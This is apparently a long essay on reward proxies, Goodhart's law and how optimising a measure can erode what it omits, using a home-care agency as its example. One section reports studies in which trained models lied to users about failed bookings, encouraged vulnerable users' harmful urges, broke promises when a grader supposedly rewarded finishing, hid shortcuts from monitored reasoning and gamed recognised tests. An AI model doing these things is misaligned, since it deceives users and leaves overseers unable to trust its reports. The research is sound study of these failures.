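Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, consider programs with several goals, each with its own reward. They prove that a single Markov reward can rank every policy, or rule for acting, in the same order as the designer does only if the designer's ranking is equivalent to ranking by a weighted sum of the separate rewards. Outside a few trivial cases, that excludes strict priorities, judging a policy by its worst result, and maximising one goal once another has reached a minimum. The score 1000 × care + profit could represent a strict priority because both quantities were whole numbers with limits, but policies can involve chance, so their average results vary continuously.

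Skalse and Abate require the reward to rank all policies correctly. If the designer only wants to make one fixed policy optimal, some Markov reward will always do so. They justify the stricter requirement by arguing that learning rarely finds the best policy in a complex environment, so the reward must also rank imperfect policies correctly.

They found similar limits for instructions about what must remain possible, such as "you should always be able to return to the start". Clients also care about what remains possible. One client may be free to dismiss her carer but never do so, while another doesn't have that freedom. If their visits are identical, a reward based only on what happens during visits gives both the same score.

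Another limit is that some goals with constraints can be met best only by a randomised policy, whereas a single reward always has a best policy that involves no randomness (*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, 2025). Suppose a robot must spend at least half its hours with clients, on average, and otherwise clean as much as possible. If it chooses a task each hour without remembering the last one, its best policy is to toss a coin. But if each hour with clients earns one fixed reward and each hour of cleaning another, tossing a coin can never earn more than always doing the task with the higher reward.

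Some researchers have responded by using more than one reward. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) develops axioms for goals in strict priority, and *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) extends learning from comparisons to several goals. The limits on Markov rewards also matter less for a reward model that scores a whole conversation, or a whole week of visit notes, because the score can depend on history. For such a model, it matters more how well people's judgements track the value.

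### Training a model to win approval

By 2023, researchers had shown that too much training on a learned reward can make results worse. More recent experiments show what models learn to do to score highly.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, users wanted to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed with an error they couldn't see. They tended to give bad ratings when the model mentioned the error. After training, the model often told users that the booking had succeeded, or tried to talk them out of the trip. In another setting, users described urges to take drugs, steal or be violent, and gave good ratings to answers that encouraged these urges, which the model learned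 to do.

Most real users wouldn't reward that kind of encouragement, so Williams and colleagues repeated the experiment with a mix of users in which only a few would. Even when those few made up 2% of users, the model learned to encourage them while giving the others appropriate advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity often showed little or no deterioration. Adding safety training improved the model's scores on safety tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. Using other language models to filter out problematic conversations worked somewhat better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

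The vulnerable users' background notes contained hints that they were gullible, which probably made them easier to identify than real people would be. The booking result doesn't depend on unusual users, though, because anyone who can't see the error may give a false answer a good rating.

A model can also learn to pursue the judgement of its grader, the process that scores its answers. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, such a model behaves like one that has learned the intended goal. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell the two kinds of model apart. They took an earlier and a later version of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training, and trained two copies of each on invented documents. One copy's documents claimed that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's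 leadership preferred honesty. The other copy's documents claimed the reverse. Each copy then faced a coding task in which it had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and finishing the task.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Earlier | 40% | 24% |
| Later | 87% | 9% |

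The documents about the grader made a difference of 16 percentage points for the earlier version and 78 for the later one. The later version looked very honest when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty, but this largely disappeared when the grader supposedly didn't. OpenAI did not release these versions of o3, and the trend was stronger in some tests than in others. Still, a developer who saw only the 9% could easily have concluded that the model had learned to keep promises.

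Google ran into a related problem by accident. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives details. During this small run, which wasn't part of any production model, signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while words about shortcuts in its reasoning fell by 61%. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, unmentioned ones became about four times as common. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often throughout.

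Gray Swan, an AI security company, tested how often 20 models took shortcuts to earn a high score instead of doing the task as intended. According to the French news report *Google Gemini 3.8 Flash triche dans les tâches quotidiennes*, the rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Current training methods therefore do not inevitably produce frequent cheating. But low rates are hard to interpret, because Højmark and colleagues also found models that recognised a test of this kind and chose the answer they expected it to reward.

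### Written principles and graded criteria

Developers can also write down what they want instead of relying on comparisons alone. Anthropic has trained models using a "constitution", a list of principles in ordinary language, and OpenAI's Model Spec describes how its models should behave. A language model can judge answers against such a text. People can read the text and object to it, which is difficult with the millions of numbers inside a reward model.

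*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) calls this approach "values-as-text". It objects that a principle can be any string of words, with nothing to show what kind of value it expresses or how it applies to a new case. For example, a rule against slurs could make an automated moderator ban members of a minority who are reclaiming one. Developers then have to keep patching the text. Anthropic and OpenAI have shown that written principles are practical, but a model could still learn to satisfy the judge who applies them rather than follow the principles, as with any other grader.

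Another option is to split the judgement into specific criteria. A grader might check whether the carer asked before moving the client, noticed uneaten food and arrived when promised. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* recommends using a varied set of measures, so that nobody can game them all without doing roughly what the designer intended. This should help when a grader can check each criterion. But someone must still decide how much each criterion counts, and a carer who meets all three could still be cold and impatient.

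*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* also assumes that some set of measurable variables captures each objective. If none does, the paper suggests that designers consider redefining the objective. That may be sensible for a vague objective, but an agency that can't find good measures of trust would be changing its aim to suit what it can measure.

### Richer descriptions of values

Comparisons leave out people's reasons. Suppose a client prefers one carer, Ann, to another, Beth. Ann may be more honest with the client, or may overlook it when the client doesn't take her tablets, or the client's son may have told his mother what to say. All three explanations produce the same comparison, but only the first suggests that the agency should look for more carers like Ann. Edelman and colleagues make this criticism of preferences in general. Someone who puts career before relationships looks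 the same in the data whether the cause is ambition or social pressure.

The proposed "thick models of value" would give values a structure and separate them from passing tastes, addictions and the effects of pressure. A thick model could record that a client values honesty because it lets her trust people. An agency could then apply her reason to a situation nobody had asked her about, such as a carer hiding bad news to keep her cheerful.

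Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also want AI systems to learn what evaluative concepts mean and how people use them to form preferences. They would restrict reward learning to narrow tasks where people are willing to trade their values off against each other. Elsewhere, they think an AI system should follow standards that suit its role, such as those of a good assistant, and that everyone with a stake in the system should help negotiate those standards. A care agency already does something similar when it trains carers to follow a professional code.

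Most of this is still a proposal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues present arguments and a research agenda, not a system that works better than one trained on comparisons. Edelman and colleagues point to some early examples but describe thick models as "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations. They hope, for example, for an assistant that understands when a user who asks about health wants "vitality and joy" rather than the longest possible life. Even if a thick model could do this, an agency would still need a way to use clients' reasons to choose between rosters.

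Their criticism of comparisons doesn't depend on whether thick models succeed. To find out whether someone values integrity, a researcher has to ask about the right conflicts, such as telling the truth when a lie would be kinder. Choosing them already requires some idea of what integrity is. An agency that wants to learn about care without defining it faces the same difficulty when it chooses which visits to show the panel.

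### The value or people's approval

A learned score estimates what the judges would approve of, so how well it represents a value depends on how well the judges can assess that value. If the agency wants clients to feel at ease, a client's own judgement is close to decisive. But a client may not know whether a carer gave the right medicine, and a nurse with the records would be a better judge of that.

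Trustworthiness is harder to learn from judgements, because much of it concerns what people do when nobody can check. A client can judge only what she sees or finds out. Training a system to earn her trust therefore rewards it for seeming trustworthy even when it isn't, as the booking experiment shows. Defenders of learning can reply that the judges had too little information, and that users who had seen the failed booking would probably have rated the false answers badly. This is a good reply for bookings and visit logs, but it doesn't help with a carer's motives, which no record shows directly.

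More information also doesn't help if the system changes what people want. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people form preferences partly through interaction, so satisfying their expressed preferences doesn't show whether a system respects them or shapes what they want. A client might give a companion robot excellent ratings after it has spent months discouraging her from seeing friends. Her ratings could be sincere, and she might understand exactly what the robot does. To object, the agency needs some basis for judging what is good for her other than her current approval, such as her earlier wish to stay in touch with her friends.

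An agency could test a learned score on visits where approval and good care are likely to conflict. For example, one carer might patiently persuade a reluctant client to take her heart tablets, while another chats pleasantly and leaves the tablets in the box. If the score ranks the second visit higher, it reflects what clients enjoy, whereas the opposite ranking is some evidence that it captures more about care, at least in cases that the judges could see clearly.

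## Working out what maximising a proxy does to what it leaves out

A home-care agency's roster model uses a proxy for trust, whether the agency counts carers, adds up questionnaire answers or predicts what a panel would approve of. Managers can compare the proxy with what they know about past rosters, and may find that it tracks trust fairly well. But a model that maximises the proxy searches for the rosters with the highest scores, and these may be very unlike any the managers have seen.

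### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart noticed a similar problem in monetary policy. In the early 1970s, many central banks tried to control inflation by setting targets for the money supply. Each bank tended to choose the measure of the money supply whose relationship to national income had been most stable. By 1975, many relationships between such measures and national income had broken down. Goodhart recalls in *Goodhart's law* (2018) that the breakdowns seemed most extreme for the measures that banks had chosen as targets. The oil shock and a property boom and bust could explain some of the decline, but not why it was worst for the targets.

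At a conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart remarked that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. The remark was a humorous "throwaway line", based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. He has since explained the pattern by saying that people change their behaviour to meet a target, and that the authorities who set it may overlook manipulation because they want to claim success. The best-known wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote in 1997 that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

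Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms:

- Regressional: a high score usually reflects some error as well as real quality. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone.
- Extremal: the proxy and the goal may have a different relationship at extreme values. Wind gauges can read too low in winds beyond their design limit, so the usual link between readings and storm damage breaks down.
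- Causal: changing the proxy may not change the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) imagines a language model whose longer answers are better only because informative answers tend to be long. Selecting for length then gives longer answers that are no better.
- Adversarial: other people respond to the proxy in pursuit of their own goals. In a story about colonial India that may not be true, British officials paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to collect the reward.

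Regressional error is unavoidable with an imperfect proxy, but it often does little damage. Suppose that trust and the errors in a trust score vary equally between rosters, are independent of each other, and both follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. If a roster scores 4 points above average, the best estimate is that its trust is 2 points above average. An agency that expected 4 will be disappointed, but the roster with the highest score is still its best choice. The other mechanisms can make a very high score a bad sign.

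### Effort moves to what the employer measures

Economists have studied the same problem in how employers pay people. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) starts from a dispute about paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to spend less time on curiosity, creative thinking and writing, which the tests didn't cover. In the paper's model, a worker divides effort between several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure.

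Suppose a home-care agency can measure a carer's punctuality but not how attentively she looks for signs of trouble. Each extra unit of effort she puts into punctuality reduces her attentiveness by k units. If she would be somewhat attentive even without a reward, and nobody minds pay that varies with luck, then the best bonus for a unit of punctuality is:

value of a unit of punctuality − k × value of a unit of attentiveness

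Suppose these values are $10 and $12. If k is 0.5, the best bonus is $4. If k is 1, the formula gives −$2, so the agency shouldn't reward punctuality at all. But doing one task might also make the other easier. A carer who arrives on time may be less rushed and notice more, in which case k is negative. If k is −0.5, the best bonus is $16, which is more than punctuality is worth by itself.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove that a fixed wage can be best even when the employer has a good measure of one task. In their example, a homeowner can measure whether a builder finishes on time, but not his courtesy or attention to detail, and the job is worthless to her if he spends no time on the unmeasured task. The builder will happily work a certain number of hours for a fixed wage and doesn't mind how he divides them, so she can tell him how to divide them. But if she adds even a small bonus for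 finishing on time, he will put all his effort into that, because both tasks are equally tiring and only one earns him more. A real builder who took some pride in courtesy might ignore a small bonus, so the result is less extreme in practice.

Some evidence from business fits the model. Fast-food companies let franchisees, who own their restaurants, keep at least 90% of sales, but usually give the managers of company-owned restaurants no explicit incentives. Holmstrom and Milgrom's explanation is that the managers are responsible for assets whose value is hard to measure, and a sales bonus would draw their attention away from those assets, whereas franchisees who neglect the assets bear the loss themselves. Companies could have other reasons for paying people this way.

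Employers can also divide the tasks between different people. In another version of the model, the best arrangement gives one worker the tasks that are easiest to measure, with strong incentives, and gives another worker the rest. A care agency could pay drivers for each delivery of shopping, and pay a fixed wage to the carers who wash and dress clients. This stops delivery pay from drawing the carers' attention away from their other work, but only if the tasks are separable. They may not be, because the carer who unpacks the shopping may be the one who notices that last week's food is still in the fridge.

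### Why omitted features fall to their minimum

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows that a feature left out of the proxy can lose resources even if no worker is responding to a bonus. In the paper's model, a state is a list of features, each with a lowest possible level. True utility and cost both change continuously and rise with every feature, and a state is allowed only if its cost stays within a budget. The proxy depends on only some of the features and rises with each of those. An optimiser moves through the allowed states until the proxy is as high as possible.

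Their first theorem is that if the optimiser settles on a state, every omitted feature is at its lowest possible level in that state. The proof runs as follows, with trust as an omitted feature and visits as a feature in the proxy:

1. Suppose the optimiser settles on a state in which trust is above its minimum.
2. Lower trust slightly. The proxy stays the same, because it doesn't depend on trust. The cost falls, because every feature costs something.
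3. Spend the saving on more visits. Cost changes continuously, so some increase in visits, perhaps a tiny one, is affordable.
4. The new state is affordable and has a higher proxy score. The optimiser therefore hadn't reached the highest score, which contradicts the supposition.

The proof doesn't use the true utility function, so the result is the same however much trust matters. The optimiser will give up trust for even the smallest gain in visits. But the theorem assumes that the optimiser can always make a small enough exchange, and real rosters contain only whole visits. Saving ten minutes may not be enough to fit in another visit, so an agency could maximise visits and still leave trust somewhat above its minimum.

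Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of the four features, and the sum of their squares can be at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement and diversity are costly to measure, and well-being is extremely hard to measure. The designers include only revenue and engagement in the proxy. Suppose that no feature can fall below 0, and that the site starts with a lot of diversity and well-being:

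| Stage | Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | True utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first, the proxy is a good guide. Raising revenue from 1 to 2 uses 3 units of the budget, while lowering diversity from 7 to 6 frees 13. Near the end, giving up the last unit of diversity frees only 1 unit of the budget, enough to raise revenue from 7 to 7.07, but the optimiser still makes the exchange. Designers who checked the proxy only during the first half would have found that it worked.

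Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this early success is guaranteed under certain conditions. They define a feature's sensitivity as the extra utility from a small increase, divided by the extra resources it uses. If a proxy contains the features with the highest sensitivity, and scores them as true utility would, then raising the proxy also raises true utility near the starting state. The result requires that the optimiser doesn't waste resources. An optimiser that destroys a lot of diversity for almost no revenue could make things worse immediately.

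### A worked example

Neth uses a smaller example with two features, happiness (x) and beauty (y). Neither can be below 0, and true utility is x + y. A state is feasible if 2^x + 2^y is at most 20, so each extra unit of either feature uses twice as much of this limit as the one before.

The best state divides the budget equally. Each feature then uses 10, so x and y are both about 3.32, and the total is about 6.64. Now suppose people maximise happiness alone because beauty is hard to measure. Beauty falls to 0, where it still uses 1 because 2^0 = 1. This leaves 19 for happiness, so x rises to about 4.25, but the total falls to about 4.25 as well.

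| Starting state | Total at the start | Total after maximising x | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (3, 3) | 6 | 4.25 | −1.75 |
| (2, 2) | 4 | 4.25 | +0.25 |

Maximising the same proxy therefore harms one world and slightly improves the other. The state (2, 2) uses only 8 of the 20 budget units, so the optimiser can do some good just by using the rest. The state (3, 3) uses 16, which leaves much less room for improvement.

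Most of the harm comes from the final increase in happiness. When x reaches 4, happiness uses 16, which leaves enough for y = 2. The total is then 6, as it was at (3, 3). Increasing happiness from 4 to 4.25 reduces beauty by 2 units.

### When the result is worse overall

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem doesn't prove that maximising a proxy is bad, since (2, 2) is a counterexample. To prove that, they use a condition that Neth calls Compactness. It requires that, for any level of utility, the set of states that are at least that good and satisfy the resource constraint is closed and bounded, ignoring the features' lowest levels. Roughly, if you keep changing the world in any direction, it eventually either violates the resource constraint or falls below that level of utility.

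If Compactness holds and some omitted feature can fall far enough, maximising any incomplete proxy eventually reduces true utility to any level, however low. A reviewer of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (NeurIPS 2020) summarises this more simply, saying that an optimal agent will do arbitrarily badly if it can reach an arbitrarily bad region.

Neth thinks Compactness is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because it holds in the example with happiness and beauty, yet someone who starts at (2, 2) still gains from maximising happiness, since beauty can't fall below 0 and this limits the damage. It is too strong because it excludes every utility function with a lower limit, and whether a proxy fails shouldn't depend on whether things could in principle get infinitely bad. Suppose true utility is 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(x + y)) instead of x + y. This function ranks every state in the same order,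 so maximising happiness is just as bad an idea, but Compactness no longer holds because the function is always between 0 and 1.

Neth suggests two other conditions. One, Minimal Balance, requires that every feasible state with the highest true utility has at least one omitted feature above its minimum. Maximising the proxy puts all the omitted features at their minimum, so under this condition it can't lead to a best state. The condition fails, for example, when x + y can be at most 5 and true utility is x + 2y. The best state then has y = 5 and x at its minimum of 0. Maximising y alone leads to the same state, so that proxy is harmless.

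Actual Balance is the condition that some omitted feature is above its minimum in the present state, and that every feasible state with this feature at its minimum is worse than the present one. When this condition holds, maximising the proxy makes things worse than doing nothing. In the earlier example, no feasible state without beauty has a total above 4.25, so the condition holds at (3, 3), where the total is 6, but not at (2, 2), where the total is 4.

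These conditions also require less information about the value than compactness does. Changing the unit or zero point of the utility function doesn't affect whether compactness holds, but other changes that preserve the order of states can. Actual Balance depends only on that order, and Neth notes that even an incomplete order is enough. So an agency that can rank rosters by overall value, but has no scale for that value, can still use Actual Balance. Minimal Balance requires even less information, since it depends only on which states are best.

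Neth's argument depends mainly on Actual Balance. Once you accept it and the theorem, the conclusion follows in one step, so someone who expects a proxy to do good overall will probably reject Actual Balance. But an agency's managers can still use it to ask whether any number of visits they can afford would make up for clients trusting their carers as little as possible, and they may be able to answer without a score for trust. If no affordable number would, maximising visits without limit will leave the agency worse off than it is today.

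The theorem also shows only where the optimiser ends up in the long run, not how fast it gets there or what happens on the way. A proxy could improve things for years before doing any harm, or do harm from the first day.

### How much a proxy loses

Neth defines two measures of the harm. Ideal proxy loss is the highest achievable true utility minus the true utility of the state that maximises the proxy. In the example, this is 6.64 − 4.25, or about 2.4. Actual proxy loss uses the true utility of the present state instead of the highest achievable, so it is 1.75 if the present state is (3, 3) and −0.25 if it is (2, 2).

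Ideal loss is the most utility worth giving up for a better objective. In this example, finding and maximising the true utility function would be worthwhile if it meant giving up 2 units of utility, but the proxy would be the better choice if it meant giving up 3. This comparison requires a common scale for the utility gained and whatever is given up to gain it, which an ordering of states doesn't provide.

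The loss can also be very small even when Minimal Balance holds. Suppose beauty matters a tenth as much, so that true utility is x + 0.1y. The best feasible state still includes some beauty (y is about 0.86), but its utility is 4.27, compared with 4.25 from maximising happiness alone. The ideal loss is therefore only about 0.02. To decide whether a proxy is good enough, an agency needs at least a rough idea of how much the omitted features matter.

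### Broad and narrow utility functions

According to Neth, anyone who applies decision theory to a real problem faces a dilemma. A broad utility function, which covers many features of the world, might plausibly capture what people value, but nobody can write it down and use it. People can write down a narrow one that covers only a few features, such as money, but maximising it will eventually do harm if the omitted features matter. Neth applies the dilemma to cost-benefit analysis and effective altruism, whose metrics are proxies.

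The figures above suggest that the seriousness of Neth's dilemma depends on how much the omitted features matter. An agency could include visits, continuity and a questionnaire score in its objective, and omit only features that matter about as much as beauty did in the last example. Its objective would be narrow, but little would go wrong. The dilemma is much more serious if people have good reason to think that they have left out something important. This is often the case with trust, which is obviously important but has no obvious good measure.

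The dilemma also assumes that people keep maximising. Neth considers changing the proxy over time or stopping when things get worse, but thinks both remedies depend on information people often lack.

### When trust pays for itself

The proof that omitted features fall to their minimum assumes that increasing any feature uses some resource. This is questionable for trust. A client who trusts her carer may open the door promptly, accept help and say what is wrong, which leaves the carer more time for other clients. But building trust also takes time, so at some point building more of it with one client means less care for others.

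In this invented example, x is the amount of care an agency delivers and y is its clients' trust, and neither can be negative. The agency can deliver at most 4 + y − y²/4 of care, and true value is x + y.

| Trust (y) | Most care possible (x) | Total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 5 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 6 | 1 | 7 |

If the agency maximises care alone, it chooses y = 2 and gets a total of 7. It doesn't let trust fall to 0, because with less trust it would deliver less care. Step 2 of the proof fails here, since lowering trust below 2 frees no resources. An agency that began with no trust would build it up to 2, where more trust no longer increases care. The best total is 8, at y = 4. Reaching it would reduce care by 1 unit and add 2 units of trust, but the objective includes only care, so the agency supplies too little trust.

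Holmstrom and Milgrom's model gives a similar result when tasks help each other, since a reward for the measured task then increases effort on the unmeasured one. This is encouraging for anyone who has to use a proxy. It suggests looking for one that the agency can't easily raise without the omitted value. The number of falls that clients report to their carers might be better than the number of visits, for example, because frightened clients tend to keep quiet. (An agency would also have to avoid rewarding falls.)

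However, maximising care protects trust only as long as the agency can't deliver more care without it. Suppose the agency could install key safes and track its carers by phone, so that visits went smoothly whether or not clients trusted anyone. The limit on care might then be 5.5 − y²/4. An agency that maximises care would switch to this system, because it allows 5.5 units of care instead of 5. Trust would fall to 0, and the total would fall from 7 to 5.5.

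The trust that survives might also be the wrong kind. To deliver care efficiently, an agency needs clients to rely on its carers to turn up and do their jobs. It doesn't necessarily need clients to believe that the carers wish them well, and according to Baier, this belief distinguishes trust from reliance.

### Holding the omitted features still

An optimiser can't harm omitted features that it can't change. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that every gain in the proxy is an equal gain in true utility if all omitted features stay at their present level and the proxy gives the remaining features the same value as the true utility function does.

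This works well in the example with happiness and beauty. If people start at (3, 3) and keep beauty at 3, they can raise happiness to 3.58, for a total of 6.58, close to the best possible 6.64. If they start at (2, 2) and keep beauty at 2, happiness can rise to 4, for a total of 6. Maximising happiness without this restriction gives 4.25 in both cases.

It is hard to know what to keep fixed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that it is hard to avoid affecting a large and unknown set of features. An agency that can't measure trust can't check directly whether trust has changed. But it could restrict what the model may change, for example by keeping every existing pairing of client and carer and letting the model choose only the routes. That protects whatever depends on the pairing, including things nobody has thought to measure, although a client might still be upset if her visit moves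 from nine o'clock to seven.

### Staying close to familiar behaviour

Another approach allows the omitted features to change but keeps the optimiser near states that people already know. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, point out that designers usually choose a proxy because it tracks the goal under some ordinary pattern of behaviour, the "base policy". In traffic, a higher average speed normally means shorter journeys. They therefore define a proxy as a score that correlates positively with the true reward under the base policy. Reward hacking occurs if maximising the proxy gives a lower true reward than the base policy does.

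They tested this definition on simulated traffic, pandemic control, blood-sugar management and a language model. In each case, the proxy initially correlated with the true reward, but optimisation broke the correlation and left the true reward lower than under the base policy. A correlation calculated from ordinary behaviour gives little information about states that rarely occur in it. If most of an agency's rosters give each client between two and six carers, the records may show that clients with fewer carers are more trusting, but not what happens if one exhausted carer makes all of a client's visits for months without a day off.

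Laidlaw and colleagues subtract from the proxy a penalty that grows as behaviour departs from the base policy. They prove that this gives a lower bound on the improvement in true reward, and that a stronger correlation between the proxy and true reward allows a smaller penalty. The penalty is based on the chi-squared divergence, which squares the change in how often each situation occurs, divides that by how often it used to occur, and adds up the results. The same change therefore adds more to the penalty when the situation used to be rare. If a type of visit rises from 50% of all visits to 60%, it contributes 0.1² ÷ 0.5 = 0.02. If it rises from 1% to 11%, it contributes 0.1² ÷ 0.01 = 1, which is fifty times as much.

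Developers of language models already use a similar penalty, but they usually compare the actions a model chooses, not the situations it ends up in. A single unusual action can lead to a long series of unfamiliar situations. In the experiments, penalties based on situations led to a higher true reward than penalties based on actions in every environment.

Both the proof and the method have drawbacks. An agency has to know how strongly its proxy correlates with trust, so it needs some way of judging trust in at least a sample of ordinary rosters. The penalty also discourages good ideas that nobody has tried, so if an agency's current rosters are bad for trust, the model would tend to keep them much as they are.

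### The size of the errors

How hard an agency can safely push a proxy also depends on how the proxy's errors are distributed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, treat a proxy as the true goal plus an error independent of the goal, and examine whether the proxy still correlates with the goal among the options with the highest proxy scores. In what they call the weak version of Goodhart's law, the correlation disappears, so pushing the proxy higher is useless. In the strong version, the correlation becomes negative, so pushing the proxy higher does harm.

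If errors follow the normal distribution, very large ones are extremely rare, and the correlation weakens only slowly as the agency becomes more selective. The strong version can occur if large errors are more common, in particular if they are more common than equally large differences in the goal. The highest scores then mostly belong to options with very large errors.

Suppose an agency scores thousands of rosters for continuity from 0 to 10, with a standard deviation of 2, and one roster in a thousand is recorded as 30 instead of 3 because someone typed an extra zero. The recorded scores still have a correlation of about 0.92 with the correct ones, but a model that picks the highest score will always pick a roster with the mistake.

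El-Mhamdi and Hoang give rough limits on how selective people can be when they choose options by a proxy. When large errors are fairly common, a correlation of 0.9 between proxy and goal justifies selecting no less than about the top half of the options. A correlation of 0.99 justifies selecting the top 14%, and selecting the top 1% requires 0.99995. The limits are much looser for normally distributed errors. By their formula, a proxy with a correlation of 0.99 would then still be informative among the top one in 50 billion options.

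Optimisation is an extreme form of selection. With five carers and ten clients, an agency that picks the best assignment selects one option from nearly ten million. If the proxy's errors are normally distributed, the formula requires a correlation of about 0.985. If large errors are fairly common, no realistic measure of trust would be good enough. The agency could instead use the proxy to discard the worst half of the rosters and choose among the rest on other grounds.

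These limits assume that errors don't depend on the true goal, which is doubtful for trust. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2025) drops this assumption and shows that if large errors are most common where the true goal is least met, selecting the highest scores can select the worst cases, with no limit to the damage. For example, a client who is afraid of her carer may tick "excellent" for every item because she worries about who will read her answers. If enough frightened clients do this, a model that maximises the questionnaire score will favour carers who frighten people.

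## Testing whether measuring or paying for a value changes it

A frightened client who ticks "excellent" gives the agency a false score. But a measure can also be accurate until someone starts using it. Suppose some carers phone their clients in the evening, on their own initiative, to check that they are all right. The agency notices that clients trust these carers more, so it starts paying carers $2 a call. (The figures are invented.)

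| | Calls a week | Value of each call to a client | Total value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the bonus | 20 | 3 | 60 |
| With the bonus | 40 | 1 | 40 |

The calls are worth less because a client used to take one as a sign that her carer was thinking of her, and now she can't tell whether it is one. The agency counts the calls correctly in both periods, so a better way of counting them wouldn't help, and the carers don't neglect anything else to make them. A model based on the earlier records would have predicted a total of 40 × 3 = 120.

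Economists call it crowding out when payment, control or measurement weakens a person's own motive. Even if the carers in this example care as much as ever, their calls are no longer evidence of it.

### The process limit

The evening calls illustrate what Carissimo and Korecki call the process limit, where optimising changes either the set of objects M or the order f. When someone weighs their imaginary fish, the weights change, but the fish do nothing they couldn't do before. Exams have a larger effect. Carissimo and Korecki treat the SAT, an American university entrance test, as a search for the best students. Once students know about the test, they can study its format or cheat on it, which they couldn't do before it existed. Students whose families can afford coaching then score higher, so f begins to rank students by wealth as well as skill.

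The SAT example combines two problems. If a student learns tricks for multiple-choice questions and otherwise studies as before, her score becomes less informative, but she is still as good a student. This is Goodhart's law, and a better exam might fix the problem. If she stops reading novels because the test doesn't cover them, the exam has changed what it was meant to measure.

Their other example is the Hawthorne effect. In their account, workers at the Hawthorne telephone equipment factory near Chicago produced more every time researchers made the lighting brighter or dimmer, and output slumped after the study. The popular explanation is that the workers were responding to being watched. Levitt and List (2009), in *Was there Really a Hawthorne Effect at the Hawthorne Plant?*, analysed the original data from the lighting experiments of 1924–27, which most experts had thought lost, and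 called the usual descriptions of the data "entirely fictional".

The engineers always changed the lighting on a Monday. Output rose on those Mondays compared with the days just before, but it rose just as much on Mondays when the lighting stayed the same. Output also fell when the experiments stopped for the summer, but in the second summer it fell in all three rooms, although only one had still been in the experiment. Levitt and List found weak signs of an effect. In one analysis, output was 3–4% higher during the experiments, but this difference disappeared when they allowed for other changes in each room from month to month. Workers also responded slightly more to changes in artificial light than to changes in daylight.

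People can still change their behaviour when someone watches them. The American home-care clients who went out less because of a tracking app are better evidence of this than the Hawthorne workers.

### Goods that depend on motives

Bruni's *Relational Goods* describes a class of goods that payment seems especially likely to change. Four authors introduced the term "relational goods" in the late 1980s, with somewhat different meanings. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum counts friendship, mutual love and civic engagement as relational goods, because the relationship itself is the good. The economist Benedetto Gui used the term for something people produce together during an encounter, such as a medical appointment, in addition to the service itself.

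Bruni combines these accounts. A relational good has value but no market price. Its value depends on who the people involved are and why they act, so nobody can supply it anonymously, and people can enjoy it only together. A dinner may produce only a meal and a business deal, or it may also produce a relational good if the guests want each other's company for its own sake.

A roster model usually describes what carers do, but not why. Let v(x, m) be the value of actions x done from motive m. The modeller estimates v from records of carers who acted from the motive they had before any reward, and looks for the x with the highest value. If the agency then rewards x, the reward may change m, in which case the estimate no longer applies. Adding motives to the description of each state would help only if the modeller also knew how the reward would change them.

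Bruni doesn't claim that rewarding a relational good always destroys it, and thinks one can arise in the middle of a business meeting, when someone takes a call from home and the participants start talking about their children. Many home carers are fond of the clients they are paid to look after. *The telos of the market and Civil economy* (Bruni, 2014) also disputes Elizabeth Anderson's view of market relations as impersonal and egoistic. Buyers and sellers can see a trade as something they do for their mutual benefit. Whether a particular payment spoils a relationship then depends on how the people involved understand it, which an agency can investigate. The agency could also pay for conditions that let a relationship develop, such as longer visits, without rewarding signs of affection.

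### Fines for late parents

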